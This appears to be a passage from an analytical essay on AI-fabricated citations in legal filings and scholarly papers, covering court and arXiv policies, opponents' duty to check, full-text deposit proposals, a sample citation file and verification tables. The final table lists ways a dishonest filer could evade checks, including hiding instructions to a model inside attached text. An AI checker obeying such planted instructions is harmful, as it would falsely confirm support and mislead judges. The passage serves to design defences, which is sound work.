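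The Florida Supreme Court also barred local courts from imposing their own AI disclosure and certification requirements, which had come to differ from court to court. Montana's state courts still had differing rules in late 2025, when only two of 22 judicial districts required filers to name the AI tool they used and certify every citation, according to westernmt.news' *Missoula, Billings Courts Create New Rules for AI-Drafted Filings*. A journalist's source said that even the clerk's office in one of those two districts didn't know about the updated rule.

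There is little evidence on whether such rules work. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reports that lawyers kept citing fictional cases after dozens of federal judges issued AI orders. The orders may still have prevented some errors, but nobody has compared similar courts with and without them.

### Whether an opponent has to look

The Court of Appeal in *Noland* refused to award fees to the other side because they hadn't reported the fabrications, apparently learning of them only from the court, and hadn't submitted evidence of their fees. WisBlawg's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* takes the ruling as a hint that competent lawyers must now watch for an opponent's fabrications too. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty*,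 goes further and treats detection as an obligation.

In the ruling, the judges withheld a reward from lawyers who had missed the errors, but didn't punish those lawyers or announce a duty to check. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about but have no general duty to check every filing by the other side.

Many judges nevertheless expect opponents to notice false citations. A federal judge in Texas wrote in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* that the court expects all parties to alert it to them. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, state appeal judges found that a brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misrepresented ten others. They asked both opposing lawyers why they had said nothing. The city's lawyer answered that she had concentrated on the part of the brief about the city. The court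 in *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025) also asked a lawyer to explain why no one had noticed the other side's invented cases until the court did its own research.

Opponents do catch many errors. In *Moulder v. Davis School District* (2026), defence lawyers found two nonexistent cases and a false quotation, and the federal district court in Utah imposed sanctions. In *Whiting*, where a footnote in the city's brief first raised suspicion, the opponents recovered more than $30,000 in fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

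Checking an opponent's citations costs the client money, and a lawyer who expects to win anyway may see no point in it. The federal government has more lawyers than most litigants, yet it didn't flag the invented cases in *Lnu*. The opposing lawyers may also be making the same mistake. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides cited cases that AI had invented, and the judge removed all four lawyers in June 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

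When the opposing party misses an error, only the judge is left to find it. Judges have the legal databases to check citations but lack the time. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* connects the extra work to a shortage of federal judges, and notes that two judges have published faulty rulings because of AI errors.

### What arXiv, conferences and publishers do

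A research paper has no opposing party to check its citations, and a preprint may have no reviewer either. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, announced penalties for authors who don't check what AI writes for them. FlowingData (2026) reproduces his post, which starts with arXiv's rule that each author is fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they were produced. If a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as hallucinated references, its authors face a one-year ban. According to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, arXiv will take their new papers after the ban only if a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them.

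ArXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and complaints from readers, according to CERN Courier (2026). ArXiv's high standard of proof protects authors whose references are untidy but real. When Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a checker, the checker flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven works existed. The high standard probably also lets some fabricated references through, because it is hard to prove that a paper does not exist.

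Research integrity experts welcomed the ban on authors who submit AI content but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October 2026. Gault (2026) reports that submissions have doubled in two years and that moderators are struggling to keep up.

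By a rough calculation, resolving false flags would be harder than looking up the references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv and three other collections, an average of 44 per paper. If October's papers matched that average, they contained about 1.8 million references. At 1.2 seconds each, the lookups would take one computer 26 days, or a few dozen computers less than a day. But if 2 percent of the references were wrongly flagged and a person needed five minutes to resolve each one (both figures are assumptions), the flags would take about 3,100 hours of work, or roughly 19 full-time staff for a month. Sending flags back to the authors before posting would shift most of that work to the people who should have the sources.

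Yin estimates that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 fabricated references and that preprint moderation and journal review catch only a fraction of them. Authors' habits are part of the problem, since 41.5 percent of the 97 researchers in a survey cited by Tay copied machine-readable references into their papers without checking them.

Conferences have also put the responsibility on authors. Under its 2026 policy, the machine-learning conference ICLR requires authors to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the result. It can reject papers that break the policy before review. Publishers have made less progress. Several told Nature, for its article *Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature. What can be done?*, that they were exploring screening tools or building their own.

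Until journals routinely screen references on receipt, readers will keep finding errors that the journals could have caught. Retraction Watch reports that a reader looked up the 14 references in an article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal, and found that 12 did not exist. An ordinary catalogue search before publication would have revealed the problem.

### Submitting the full text of every source

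In *Guarding against artificial intelligence–hallucinated citations*, published in *European Science Editing* in July 2025, Glynn (2025) proposes that journals ask authors for evidence instead of a promise, by having them submit the full text of every cited source with the manuscript. Glynn, a librarian at the University of Louisville, argues that the burden belongs with the author because it is easy to show that a real source exists but slow or impossible to prove that an invented one doesn't.

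Only editors and reviewers would see the files. Authors could submit just the relevant chapter of a book, and could scan or photograph printed sources. Glynn expects this to add little work, because responsible authors have already read the full text of what they cite. He compares the proposal to rules on depositing research data, which 320 journals had adopted by March 2025.

Copyright is the main legal obstacle. Glynn relies on the American doctrine of fair use, particularly a 2013 ruling by a federal court in Texas. The court allowed a law firm to copy scientific articles for patent applications because the copies served as evidence that the articles existed. The comparison is reasonable, but one trial court's ruling on patents doesn't settle the question for journals, and many countries have no equivalent exception. Glynn would let authors justify exceptions when they submit, and give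 a permanent identifier or catalogue link for each excepted source. Editors would then have to investigate only the exceptions.

Paywalls are a bigger problem for a small journal without a university library than for the author, who needs access to read the source anyway. Depositing sources would give the journal's reviewers texts they might not otherwise be able to open, but the journal would have to store thousands of copyrighted files securely and run software to search them. A cheaper version would ask for each source's hash and the paragraph around the cited passage, and require the full text only for sources that no catalogue lists. Reviewers could not read beyond that paragraph for catalogued sources, but the journal would hold much less copyrighted text.

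Glynn acknowledges that authors could still fabricate whole articles, but argues that this would take too much effort to attract careless users of AI. That argument is less convincing now than it was in early 2025, since a model can write a plausible article in minutes. But Glynn is still right that nobody fabricates and uploads a complete article by accident, so deposit should stop most honest authors from citing a source that doesn't exist.

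Courts could adopt full-text deposit more easily than journals could. American court opinions are not copyrighted, though Westlaw's added summaries are, and many opinions are free on CourtListener. The greater concern is the burden on people without lawyers, who account for most of the American cases in Charlotin's database. Law360 reports that scholars worry AI orders may create more barriers for them. A litigant who had to print the opinions would spend $60 on that alone, assuming 30 opinions of 20 pages each at 10 cents a page.

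Electronic filing could reduce that burden. A court's filing website could look up the citations, attach the opinions it finds and warn the filer about any it can't find before accepting the document. A self-represented litigant who has trusted a chatbot could then remove an invented case and avoid a sanction for citing it.

### A citation file for one brief

Suppose a brief cites 30 authorities: 24 court opinions, 4 statutes and 2 journal articles. It relies on them for 45 claims and quotes them 20 times, with cuts or bracketed changes in 5 of the quotations. These figures are assumptions. The lawyer files the brief with the text of every authority and a machine-readable list of citations. One entry could look like this:

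```
authority:       7 of 30, court opinion
name:            Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.
address:         114 Cal. App. 5th 426
court, year:     California Court of Appeal, 2025
cited page:      446
claim:           Lawyers may use AI if they check its work
place in brief:  page 12, line 8
quotation:       "nothing inherently wrong with an attorney
                 appropriately using AI"
position:        first and last character in attached text
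attached text:   noland.txt
obtained from:   court's website, 3 December 2026
hash:            SHA-256 of noland.txt
read by:         name of lawyer, 4 December 2026
```

The table shows how the work would be divided if a free database lacked about 10 percent of the opinions and had no usable text for about 20 percent of the rest. Liu and colleagues found rates close to these for CourtListener.

| Check | What software does | What is left to a person |
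|---|---|---|
| Complete list | Extracts the citations from the brief and compares them with the file | Citations in unusual forms |
| Existence | Looks up the 24 opinions and 2 articles, and compares names, courts and years | 4 statutes and about 2 missing opinions |
| Authentic copy | Compares about 18 opinions with the database's own text | The other 12 authorities |
| Unchanged file | Recomputes 30 hashes | Nothing |
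| Quotation match | Searches the attached texts for 20 quotations | 5 quotations with cuts or brackets |
| Later rulings | Looks up 24 opinions in a citator | Any later decision that the citator flags |
| Support | Ranks the 45 claims by how doubtful they look | All 45 claims |

At an assumed five minutes per claim, reading the cited passages for all 45 claims takes 3 hours and 45 minutes. The lawyer who signs the brief has to do this reading anyway. A judge could instead check 10 claims chosen at random in 50 minutes. If 5 of the 45 claims were unsupported, the judge would have a 73 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Finding one would give the judge good reason to read the rest. The lawyer couldn't know in advance which claims the judge would pick.

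Careful writers need these checks too. The Ninth Circuit's order in *Lnu*, as filed, cites one passage from *Noland* at "336 Cal. App. 5th", a volume that doesn't exist yet. The opinion is in volume 114 of that series, and 336 is its volume number in a different series. A lookup would flag the mistake immediately.

The order also swaps the hallucination rates that Varun Magesh's study found for Westlaw's and Lexis's tools. The study exists and contains both numbers, so finding this error requires checking whether the study supports what the order says about each tool.

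### How a dishonest filer could pass each check

Most of the lawyers in the sanction cases seem to have been careless at first and dishonest only after a judge questioned them. Someone who intended to deceive from the start could prepare for each check.

| Check | How to satisfy it dishonestly | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Sign without reading anything | Any later check of the sources |
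| Complete list | Leave the false citation out of the file | Software that extracts citations from the brief itself |
| Existence | Cite a real case for something it doesn't contain | Reading the case |
| Quotation match | Insert the invented sentence into the attached opinion | Comparison with the court's own copy |
| Hash | Hash the altered opinion | A hash or signature from the court that issued it |
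| Timestamp | Timestamp the altered opinion before filing | The same comparison, since a timestamp doesn't show who wrote the text |
| Publisher's signature | Quote a genuine sentence without its qualification | Reading the sentences around it |
| Support check by a model | Hide instructions to the model in the attached text | Removing invisible text, or having a person read the page |

The filer could also avoid most of the checks by deleting the citation and keeping the claim, as the lawyers in *Couvrette* did. Software could list every statement of law without a citation, but a person would have to decide which statements need one.

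Research papers are easier to forge because there is often no official copy to compare them with. An author could post an invented preprint on a personal website, cite it and submit the same file to the journal. An editor could ask for a record from an established repository, but some repositories accept almost anything. For an important claim, the editor might therefore have to contact the supposed authors.

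A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case can blame a chatbot, a subordinate or haste. But if the lawyer files a real opinion with a forged sentence added, the court can compare it with the original, and the difference is hard to explain as a mistake.
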